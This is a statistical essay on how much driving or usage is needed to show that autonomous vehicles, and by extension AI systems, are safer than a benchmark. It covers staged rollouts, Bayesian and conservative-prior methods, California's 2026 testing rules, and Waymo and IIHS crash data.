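| True improvement over human drivers | Deaths: RAND formula | Deaths: exact test | Deaths allowed | Reported injuries: exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.3 billion miles | 12.9 billion | 121 | 183 million |
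| 50% | 1.13 billion | 1.78 billion | 12 | 25 million |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 | 8.2 million |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 | 6.2 million |

Proving a 20% reduction in deaths takes about 22 times as many miles as proving an 80% reduction, because a smaller difference is harder to distinguish from chance. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a fleet that is 20% safer would cause about 99. The difference of 25 deaths is about 2.5 times the typical chance variation in the fleet's total, which is about 10 (the square root of 99). That ratio is what 95% confidence and 80% power together require.

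With a quarter of the miles, the gap would shrink to about six deaths, but the total would still vary by about five by chance. This is because the gap grows in proportion to the miles driven, while random variation grows only in proportion to their square root. In the RAND formula, the required miles are proportional to (1 − A)/A², where A is the improvement as a fraction, so halving a small improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 5% improvement in deaths would require 215 billion miles, which would take their fleet nearly 10,000 years.

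Safer fleets in the table need shorter tests, but no test can be shorter than 275 million miles, because even a fleet with zero deaths must drive that far to pass. To have an 80% chance of passing at that distance, a fleet's death rate must be at least 93% lower than that of human drivers.

Every figure in the injury column is much smaller than the one for deaths because human drivers injure people about 70 times as often as they kill them. Proving a given improvement takes the same number of expected harms, whatever the harm, and common harms reach that number sooner. But a reduction in injuries doesn't prove an equal reduction in deaths. The figures for both are also somewhat too low, because the RAND benchmarks count people rather than crashes, and counts of people vary more than the Poisson distribution allows.

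A planner can easily choose the wrong row because the true improvement is unknown. Suppose a company expects 80% fewer deaths and plans for 578 million miles with up to two deaths allowed. If the true reduction is 50%, the cars have only a 39% chance of passing. If they fail, a regulator may conclude that they are no better than human drivers, even though the stage was too small to reliably show a 50% reduction. A sensible planner would size the stage for the smallest improvement that would justify expansion, not the one the company hopes for.

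Passing also shows only that a fleet's death rate is below the human rate. If a fleet passes with two deaths in 578 million miles, the upper bound on its death rate is exactly the human rate, so the result does not show that its rate is 80% lower, or even 50% lower. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* deals with this by setting the permitted rate at a chosen fraction of the human rate. If that fraction is half, every distance calculated above doubles for the same number of allowed deaths, and fewer fleets will be good enough to pass.

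### Uncertain benchmarks

All of these calculations treat the human rate as known. Kalra and Paddock note that it is uncertain because one year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, people fail to report many injuries and crashes, and human driving keeps changing. The American death rate fell 37%, from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Over a test lasting decades, the human rate could easily change by more than the improvement the test was meant to detect.

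Random error in the benchmark matters little when human drivers have covered far more miles than the new system. Waymo's vehicles had 34 airbag-deployment crashes in 71.1 million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 1.65 per million miles. Waymo kept both rates fixed and varied the number of human miles behind the benchmark. Above 100 million human miles, the confidence interval hardly changed, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from Waymo's 34 crashes. As far as random error is concerned, a benchmark from one large city is therefore about as good as one from the whole country.

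It is a different matter when both sides have similar exposure. An AI developer might give half of its users a new model and leave the other half on the old one. Each group's count of harms is then subject to luck, and the planner has to add the two sources of variation together:

n = (r + H) × (2.487/(H − r))²

Here n is the exposure of each group and H is the old model's rate. Showing a 20% reduction requires 1.8/0.8, or 2.25, times as much exposure in each group as the new model would need against a known benchmark. If the old model causes one harm per million conversations, each group needs about 278 million conversations, compared with about 124 million for the new model alone against a known benchmark.

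More exposure cannot correct a biased benchmark. RAND puts the rate for human drivers at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or 103 after adjusting for unreported ones. A fleet with 85 injuries per 100 million miles would be 10% worse than the reported human rate and 17% better than the adjusted one. A billion miles of driving would establish the fleet's rate quite precisely, but it would not show which human rate is the right comparison.

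### Proving that a system is not much worse

A regulator could ask for less than proof of improvement. Kalra and Paddock suggest a *non-inferiority test*, in which the developer has to show only that the cars are worse than human drivers by no more than a small margin, M. This raises the permitted rate from H to H(1 + M) and widens the gap that the test has to detect.

For cars that really have 20% fewer deaths, a margin of 10% widens the gap from 20% of the human rate to 30%. By the RAND formula, this reduces the required distance from 11.3 billion miles to about 5 billion. The benefit is smaller for much safer cars, whose gap was already wide. With 80% fewer deaths and a margin of 20%, the exact test needs 363 million miles and allows one death, compared with 578 million miles and two deaths to prove improvement.

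Cars that are exactly as safe as human drivers can also pass a non-inferiority test. With a 10% margin, they would have an 80% chance of passing after about 57 billion miles, whereas no amount of driving could reliably show that they were safer than human drivers.

Someone still has to decide how large a margin is acceptable. If self-driving cars did all the driving in the United States, a margin of 10% would allow about 3,300 more deaths a year than human drivers caused in 2013.

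## How far the evidence from one stage supports a larger one

A staged rollout expands when no serious harm is detected in the current stage, but that result is weak evidence about how safe the larger stage will be.

If a stage of n units of exposure produces no harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 3/n. Suppose the next stage is g times as large. A system whose true rate is at the bound would then cause an average of

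(3/n) × gn = 3g

harms in that stage. For example, an AI agent completes 100,000 tasks without deleting anyone's data, and its developer plans a stage of a million tasks. The agent could delete data 30 times in that stage without contradicting its clean record. The size of the first stage cancels out, so a tenfold step carries the same bound of 30 harms after 100 tasks or 100 million.

A Bayesian with a flat prior can calculate the chance that the next stage will also be clean. At rate r, the next gn units are clean with probability e^(−rgn). Averaging this over all possible rates, weighted by their density n·e^(−rn) after the clean stage, gives

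∫ e^(−rgn) · n·e^(−rn) dr = n/(n + gn) = 1/(1 + g)

For a tenfold step, the chance is 1/11, or about 9%. Littlewood and Strigini derive the same formula for software that has run for some time without failing, which gives it only an even chance of running for as long again without failing. The Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to low rates, changes the formula to 1/√(1 + g) and raises the chance for a tenfold step to 30%. Both results apply to someone who knows only the system's record.

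### A ladder of stages

If nothing important changes between stages, all the earlier ones count as evidence for the next. Combining them adds little when the stages grow quickly. If every stage is g times the size of the last, the earlier stages together are only about 1/(g − 1) times the size of the next one. The bound on harms in the next stage therefore settles at 3(g − 1), which is 27 for tenfold stages and 3 for doublings.

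Suppose a company starts with 50,000 miles, the length of one of California's testing phases, and wants to reach the 275 million miles without a death that would show, with 95% confidence, that its cars kill no more often than human drivers. With tenfold growth, it gets there in the fifth stage:

| Stage | Miles in the stage | Earlier miles without a death | Upper bound on expected deaths in the stage | Deaths human drivers would cause |
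|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 30 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 5 million | 550,000 | 27 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 50 million | 5.6 million | 27 | 0.5 |
| 5 (ends at the target) | 219 million | 56 million | 12 | 2.4 |

If each stage covers twice the miles of the previous one, the company needs 13 stages. The bound is six deaths for the second stage and four for the third, then stays slightly above three until the last stage, which can be shorter. If the company went straight from 50,000 miles to 275 million, the bound would be about 16,500 deaths.

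Expanding in smaller steps limits the damage if the cars turn out to be dangerous, but it doesn't make the cars safer. With a flat prior on the death rate, a company that has driven 50,000 miles without a death has a 1 in 5,500 chance (50,000/275 million) of reaching 275 million without one, however it divides up the distance. Suppose the cars kill an average of one person per million miles, about 90 times the rate for human drivers. Over 275 million miles, they would kill about 275 people. If the company stops at the end of the first stage with a death, the average falls to 3.6 deaths with stages that multiply the total mileage by ten, and 1.5 with stages that double it. (Each average is the sum, over all stages, of the expected deaths in a stage times the chance that the company reaches it.) The averages would be similar for cars ten times safer. A staged rollout can therefore protect people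 well even when it provides very little evidence of safety, provided that someone notices the deaths and stops the rollout.

### How much harm is tolerable

The same arithmetic can set the size of the next stage. If H is the largest expected number of harms that the company or regulator will tolerate in that stage, then

next stage ≤ (H/3) × past harm-free exposure

If three harms are tolerable, the next stage can be as large as all the earlier ones together. If only one is tolerable, the next stage can be a third of that size, and the company needs 30 more stages to get from 50,000 miles to 275 million. The tolerable number depends on how bad the harm is, since three dented bumpers might be acceptable for the sake of learning about a new system, but three deaths would not.

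Some harms are so bad that even one is unacceptable, such as an AI model helping someone to kill thousands of people. A developer might want the expected number of such harms in the next stage to be no more than 0.01, which limits that stage to 1/300 of past exposure. After a year with no harms, the next stage could last 29 hours with the same number of users, or three hours with ten times as many. Because each stage would have to be smaller than the last, expansion has to be justified by something other than a count of zero harms.

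### Evidence from before the first stage

If a car has driven 50,000 miles without killing anyone, the rule of three still allows a rate of one death every 17,000 miles, but few people would believe the rate is that high. The car's careful design, simulations and closed-track tests are also evidence about its safety, but they are hard to turn into a number. A Bayesian needs a probability for every possible harm rate, while an engineer can usually defend only something much vaguer, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal.

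*Conservative Bayesian inference* works with the vague statement alone. Many different priors are consistent with it, and the method picks the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies this to a car designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car meets that goal. The claim to prove is that its death rate is no higher than the human rate, p. In the worst case, all the remaining probability, 1 − θ, sits at a rate just above p, because faults that rare are the hardest for a clean record to rule out. For 95% confidence, the number of miles without a death is then approximately

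n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/p

For θ = 0.9, the numerator is 0.75 instead of the rule of three's 3.00, so the car needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. For θ = 0.1, the numerator is 5.1 and the car needs 476 million miles. The two methods require the same mileage when θ is about 0.49, so an assessor who thinks the car is more likely than not to have missed its goal will need more miles than the rule of three requires.

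The conservative method never supports a claim that the car is safer than its design goal, however far it drives. A single death also greatly weakens the case for safety. To show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, a flat prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.9 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the car meets its goal. In the worst case, a car that meets its goal is so safe that it would almost never have caused that death, so the death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it.

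### Bootstrapping

Bishop and colleagues address the more modest question of how likely the system is to get through its next period of operation without a mishap, rather than its mishap rate over its lifetime. They describe a process they call "confidence bootstrapping", in which some initial confidence justifies a small stage, and completing that stage without a mishap justifies a larger one.

In the simplest version, the assessor gives a probability P that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. If it does have faults, they cause mishaps at some unknown rate q. After n clean units, the chance that the next gn are also clean is

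[P + (1 − P)e^(−qn(1 + g))] / [P + (1 − P)e^(−qn)]

The method uses the value of q that makes this chance lowest. That value is intermediate, because a fault with a high q would probably have caused a mishap already, and one with a very low q probably won't cause one in the next stage either. For P = 0.9 and a next stage five times as large as all past operation, the worst fault would have caused 0.37 mishaps on average so far and would cause about 1.9 in the next stage. Even at this q, the chance of a clean next stage is 94%, compared with 17% under a flat prior.

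The table combines Bishop and colleagues' results with the flat-prior formula:

| Next stage as a multiple of past exposure | Chance it is clean, flat prior | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 2 | 33% | 77% | 88% | 97% |
| 5 | 17% | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 9% | 86% | 93% | 99% |
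| 100 | 1% | 89% | 95% | 99% |

If the next stage is no larger than past exposure, a clean record raises an assessor's confidence from 82% to 95%. The record adds little for a stage 100 times as large as past exposure, where an assessor who wants to be 95% confident must be about 95% confident before counting the record. The risk across all stages can never exceed 1 − P, where P is the probability that the system has no faults, because a system without faults stays safe at any scale.

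This confidence also covers less calendar time when the fleet is growing. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years without a mishap, and P is 92%. That supports 95% confidence in five times as much operation, which would take those five vehicles another ten years. If the company instead starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet completes the same amount of operation in only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that extends the period to more than 15 months. If a fleet adds the same number of vehicles every month from the start, the confidence covers a further period about 1.45 times as long as the fleet has already run, whatever that number is.

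*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives a similar account of aircraft certification. An aircraft type might make 100 million to a billion flights over its lifetime, but only about 1,000 test flights before certification. Those test flights can't show that the type will be safe for its whole lifetime. Together with evidence from its development, though, they may be enough to show that a small fleet will be safe for the first six months. Safe operation during those months is then evidence that a larger fleet will be safe for the next six.

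Bishop and colleagues think it could be reasonable to assume that a driverless truck in a mine has no dangerous faults, because a simple safety monitor can brake for obstacles. They don't think this is reasonable for self-driving cars on public roads, which depend on machine learning and meet far more complicated situations. For those cars, they instead assume a very low accident rate, which works only as long as that rate adds little risk. In their example, a decision maker is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. That would support a test fleet growing from one car in the first month to three in the second and nine in the third, with 90% confidence of no accidents. The approximation holds for about the first million kilometres.

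The argument no longer holds after a single mishap, because a mishap proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider abandoning the argument a reasonable response to an early mishap, but any large fleet of ordinary cars will eventually have a mishap, even if the cars are acceptably safe. Their method therefore suits the early stages of a rollout better than the later ones.

### The case that it can't be done

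In 1993, two papers argued that testing could not show that software was reliable enough for the most critical uses. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so ten copies running day and night would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure.

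Engineers fix faults as they find them, so a system should be better at the end of a staged rollout than at the beginning, but the improvement can slow as testing continues. Using data from six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli extrapolated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs from one of them to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last bug would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns in tests of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

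This happens because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A pilot with ten machines would almost certainly miss any particular fault of that kind, but across 5,000 machines it would cause an error about once a year.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted in principle that other evidence counts, but they objected to how much it would have to prove. Someone who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000, has to believe it almost completely before the test begins. The bootstrapping paper, which Strigini also co-wrote, doesn't refute this, because it makes a smaller claim, about the next stage only, and shows how much prior confidence that claim requires. In the 2025 exchange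 with Jones, Strigini still held that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

The conclusion then depends on whether the prior confidence is justified, and experts have sometimes been badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of failed safety assessments. Strigini (2025) illustrated the effect of such errors in a workshop talk. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner types crash at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% crash once in 100. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that the certifiers were wrong.

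Safe flights reduce that risk, but how quickly depends on how often bad types crash. If they crash once in 100 flights, 1,000 flights without a crash practically rule out a bad type, and the risk on the next flight is about 1 in 7 million. If they crash once in 1,000 flights, a bad type has a good chance of completing 1,000 flights without a crash, and the risk on the next flight is still about 1 in 25,000. Early stages are therefore good at exposing terrible systems but much worse at exposing moderately bad ones.

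### When past exposure stops counting

All of this assumes that the next stage differs from the earlier ones only in size. In the exchange with Jones, Strigini agrees that such assumptions are normally wrong. The calculation is still useful as a best case, because if all the earlier evidence is not enough to support a claim, part of it won't be either.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give partial credit to old evidence, which companies often count either in full or not at all. In their example, a self-driving car has operated safely in a city during autumn and winter, and now has to operate there in spring and summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter driving situations but only 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. On these assumptions, 1,000 safe situations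 in winter count as about 120 in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about summer.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies the same calculation to a new city or a new software version. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers, given the 90% prior confidence. The table shows how many more miles the new version needs to support the same claim.

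| Confidence that the new version is no worse than the old | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt requires 19 million miles. In the last row, the new version needs more than the 69 million miles the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's design but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. If the same design evidence applies directly to the new version, the assessor should use it.

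The method produces another odd result if the old version has an extremely long clean record. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles on the old version increase the number the new version needs. Such a record suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, and a new version could easily be worse than that, so the small initial doubt about whether it is as good matters more.

Earlier exposure can be irrelevant to new users even when the system stays the same. Of the developer's 3 million harm-free conversations, 30,000 were with teenagers. If the next stage is a product for schools with another 3 million conversations, all with teenagers, the relevant growth factor is 100 (3 million divided by 30,000), and the bound is 300 harms. Using all the earlier conversations would give a bound of only three. A developer should therefore calculate the growth factor separately for any group whose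 risk might be different, and for new cities, languages and kinds of task.

Old records may also lack details needed to answer a new question. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor that can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real hazard. They show that if a log records only that the monitor failed, not how, even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can become dangerously overconfident.

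### Pooling versions or restarting the count

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the version of the software the claim is about, so each version needs some road testing of its own. A company that updates its software often would have to restart its count of test miles with each update. If ten versions each drive a million miles without a serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.3 per million miles when all the miles are pooled, but 3 per million miles for the newest version alone.

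Waymo pools data from all versions of its system because splitting the data would reduce statistical power. It points out that safety researchers commonly pool versions, and even combine different manufacturers' systems when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo's mileage has also grown so fast that recent driving dominates the total. About two-thirds of the 220.6 million rider-only miles it had driven by March 2026 came after the first 71 million.

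Waymo pools its figures mainly to measure the effect its driving has had compared with that of the human drivers around it. Pooling is sensible for that purpose, but it is a poor way to find out whether the latest release is safe, because a long good record can hide a bad new version. Through March 2026, Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or worse, where human drivers would have had about 50 over the same miles. If the newest software had driven 10 million of those miles and was no safer than a human driver, it would have added only about two crashes to the total, and the pooled figures would still have shown a reduction of about 90%.

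Waymo assesses the safety of each new release separately, testing it against acceptance criteria before release and using the crash record afterwards to check that this procedure works. The record is then evidence about the procedure, and that evidence can apply to new software in a way that miles driven with earlier software can't. But the number of releases limits its strength. To estimate the chance that a development method that has always succeeded will succeed again, Littlewood and Strigini use the same formula as Laplace's rule of succession. After ten good releases, the formula gives the next one a 92% chance of being good, and reaching 99% would take 98 good releases. They think even these figures are probably optimistic, since a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

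For some harms, a company as large as Waymo could test each software release without counting the miles driven by earlier ones. The human benchmark is 0.23 serious crashes per million miles, so a release must drive 13 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so a release running on the whole fleet could cover that distance in weeks. If it were as safe as Waymo's past average, it would have about an 84% chance of doing so without a serious crash. To show the same for deaths, a release would need closer to 275 million miles without one, and the software would almost certainly change before any release drove that far.

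## Robotaxi stages compared with the miles required

Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. For heavy trucks, each phase is 500,000 miles, for a total of a million, as CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* notes.

Waymo's whole fleet now covers 50,000 miles in about two hours. If a company's cars have no injury crashes in a 50,000-mile phase, the upper bound on their injury-crash rate is 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. For serious-injury crashes, the same bound is nearly 290 times the benchmark of 0.21. A fleet that had injury crashes ten times as often as human drivers would still have about a 15% chance of completing the phase without one.

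### Where California's figures came from

According to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the department based the 50,000 miles on testing data from companies that had already applied for and received driverless permits. It based the truck figure on the mileage of truck fleets in other states, and considered a higher number appropriate because trucks travel faster and further. In the department's judgement, a company that has driven this far has enough experience to apply. The department did not derive either figure from a tolerable rate of harm, and the 50,000-mile threshold reflects how much testing earlier applicants happened to do. The department held three rounds of public comment before adopting the rules, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* lists only non-substantive changes to the light-vehicle mileage needed for a driverless testing permit.

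The department also says it will decide each application individually, using the company's safety case and operating data as well as its mileage. The test miles must cover the roads and conditions in which the company wants to operate. Makers of light vehicles must drive all their test miles in California, because the department considers places like San Francisco unusually complex. For a driverless testing permit, truck makers can drive up to 400,000 of the required 500,000 miles on comparable roads in other states.

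A company that wants to expand what its existing permit covers needs only 25,000 more miles for light vehicles. The department reasons that the new application builds on the original safety case and tests. That may be sensible, but it relies almost entirely on the old evidence. Even a 1% doubt about whether that evidence still applies can add millions of miles to the number needed to support a claim about deaths.

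A phase of 50,000 miles can still expose frequent faults. An event that happens once every 16,700 miles on average has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in that distance. Companies applying for driverless deployment must report to the department their collisions, braking events and immobilisations from the previous 12 months. An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or take over manually. The department started hearing about them when driverless cars became more common in 2021 and 2022. A fleet that had one every 5,000 miles (an invented figure) would have about ten in a phase, enough to estimate the rate roughly and to notice if a software update made it much worse.

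Miles with a safety driver are harder to interpret because the driver should take over whenever the car gets into trouble, so a harm-free record shows that the car and driver are safe together. California used to make companies report every "disengagement", or each time the self-driving mode switched off. The new rules instead require reports of system failures that made the test driver take over. The California DMV says the old count gave little insight into safety because it mixed real failures with routine and precautionary interventions.

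### From 7 million miles to 271 million

Waymo has driven more than 5,000 times the mileage of one of California's phases. The table combines Waymo's own figures with earlier ones from The Verge Today, EVMagz, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) and Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*.

| Data up to | Total rider-only miles | Added since the previous row |
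|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 7.1 million | – |
| June 2024 | 22.2 million | 15 million |
| June 2025 | 96 million | 74 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 31 million |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 44 million |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 50 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 51 million |

Total mileage nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, but the last two quarters added almost the same number of miles. The latest quarter added only 23% as many miles as all earlier driving combined. For a harm that had never occurred before that quarter, the upper bound on the expected number of cases during it would have been about 0.7, compared with 27 in a rollout with tenfold stages.

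Testing for each kind of harm requires a different number of miles. The next table gives the distance a fleet must cover to show that it is better than human drivers if it causes no harms, and the distance if it causes up to two. A fleet that is 80% safer than human drivers has an 87% chance of causing no more than two harms over the second distance.

| Harm | Human benchmark per million miles | Miles needed with no harms | Miles needed with up to two | When Waymo had driven that far |
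|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.7 million | By 2023 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3.9 million | By 2023 |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million | 30 million | Second half of 2024 |
| Death | 0.011 (national rate, 2013) | 275 million | 578 million | Around the end of 2027, at the present pace |

The published results followed roughly this order. The study of 7.1 million miles could already show a large reduction in injury crashes. Showing a reduction in serious injuries required the study of 56.7 million miles by Kusano and colleagues (2025). According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) refocused its online safety hub on the most severe outcomes.

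### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo published its latest update on 24 September 2026, with data up to the end of June, and its hub still showed those figures in late November. The hub gives the percentage reduction for each outcome and the number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate counts follow:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
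| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% |

With three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the serious crash rate is 0.029 per million miles, or about 13% of the human benchmark. At 56.7 million miles, with about two serious crashes, the bound was still close to half the benchmark. It has fallen since then mostly because total mileage grew nearly fivefold with only about one more serious crash.

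The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 404. In front-to-rear crashes, where one vehicle runs into the back of another, they had 88 where human drivers would have had 169. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The hub counts every crash regardless of who was at fault, so even a car that never made a mistake would have some crashes on its record.

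The human figures come from police reports and state mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Within each county, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense areas. For injury crashes, it raises the human rate to allow for the 32% that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%.

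The adjustment matters more for the number of people Waymo has protected. In the September update, Waymo wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, and called its assumption of only one injured person per crash conservative. But 841 is the difference between an estimated number of human crashes and Waymo's actual number. Using only police-reported crashes, the difference is about 510. So 841 isn't a minimum, though the true figure may well be nearer to it than to 510.

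### Disputes over benchmarks and roads

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticised Waymo's data because its cars drive only on city roads that it has mapped in advance. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the comparison is fair for the roads it covers. Waymo says it has driven only limited freeway miles so far and plans to report them separately when it has enough for a statistical comparison.

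This answers the objection that the comparison is unfair, but it leaves no published evidence for freeways, where Waymo is expanding. In August 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon test without a driver on freeways in Dallas, the last step before offering those routes to the public. Snow raises a similar problem, because Waymo is preparing to run without drivers in Denver and none of the cities in the data gets much snow. A company therefore has much less evidence about freeways and snow than its total mileage suggests.

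Another dispute is about which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. Its benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and old cars with poor safety equipment. A careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are now. It would also be difficult to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

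Insurance claims help answer the part of the objection about old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference. However, the insurance trade group NAMIC says its industry still needs credible data on how often losses occur, how severe they are, what causes them and what repairs cost (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Until it has that data, NAMIC sees no basis for pricing automated miles differently from human ones.

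Robotaxis also spend some of their time driving empty, on the way to a passenger or a charging depot, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo accepts that this accounts for part of the reduction in injuries. But it can't explain the 95% reduction in crashes that inflate the airbags, because a Waymo car's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

The benchmark can also change between updates. Between the March and June 2026 data, the human rate of serious crashes fell from 0.44 to 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and from 0.12 to 0.10 in Phoenix. Changes of this size make little difference to a 95% reduction, but they could decide the result in a city with barely enough miles for a test.

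### An independent study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published its own comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, in July 2026. The researchers started with the crash reports that self-driving companies sent to the federal road safety agency from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or weren't really crashes, which left 736 crashes.

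Many of those 736 were too minor to compare with the crashes human drivers report. Until 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and often don't even then. The researchers therefore judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident. They counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, but not if someone had complained of pain and then left the scene. This left 22% of the crashes, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no driver.

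TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all the crashes counted and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. IIHS selected these crashes by its own method, yet the injury result is almost identical to the 82% on Waymo's hub. This is good evidence that Waymo's result doesn't depend on Waymo's own choices about what to count.

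The results for individual cities were less consistent. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but that is for injury crashes over a longer period. IIHS included minor crashes, and about half of all crashes go unreported, so its method probably makes human drivers look better than they are. The Austin sample was small because Waymo had driven only 14,000 rider-only miles there by June 2024. By June 2026, after 21 million miles, its injury crashes there were 84% below the benchmark.

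IIHS was much less satisfied with the federal reporting system. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and Waymo is the only company in the study that publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion."

### A smaller company without a rate

IIHS found ten crashes involving vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, that a person would probably have reported to the police, but it could not calculate a crash rate because it did not have the mileage. Human drivers would have about ten such crashes in 2.5 million miles. If Zoox had driven less than that in automated mode, its observed rate would be worse than the human one. It would need to have driven at least 4.2 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was better.

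California's new rules will partly fix this by requiring every company with a deployment permit to report its mileage to the state each quarter, so researchers can calculate rates there. The rates will still be very uncertain for small fleets. A company with a million driverless miles could just about show that it injures people less often than human drivers do, if it had no injury crashes. To show the same for serious injuries, it would need about 14 million miles without one.

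### City by city

Even Waymo has driven far fewer miles in any single city than it has overall. Its cars had recorded no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta by March 2026, and still none by June. The strength of this evidence depends on how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles. The last column gives the chance that a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none.

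| City and date | Rider-only miles | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, March 2026 | 51.8 million | 7.8 | 0.04% |
| Los Angeles, June 2026 | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.004% |
| Austin, March 2026 | 15.8 million | 2.7 | 7% |
| Austin, June 2026 | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta, March 2026 | 5.4 million | 1.2 | 30% |
| Atlanta, June 2026 | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

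Luck is a very poor explanation for Waymo's record in Los Angeles, but it could still plausibly explain the one in Atlanta. A record with no serious crashes is significant at the 5% level only once human drivers would be expected to have had three over the same distance, which takes 13.6 million miles at Atlanta's benchmark. At its spring 2026 pace of about 3.2 million miles a quarter, Waymo would have reached that distance around the middle of November.

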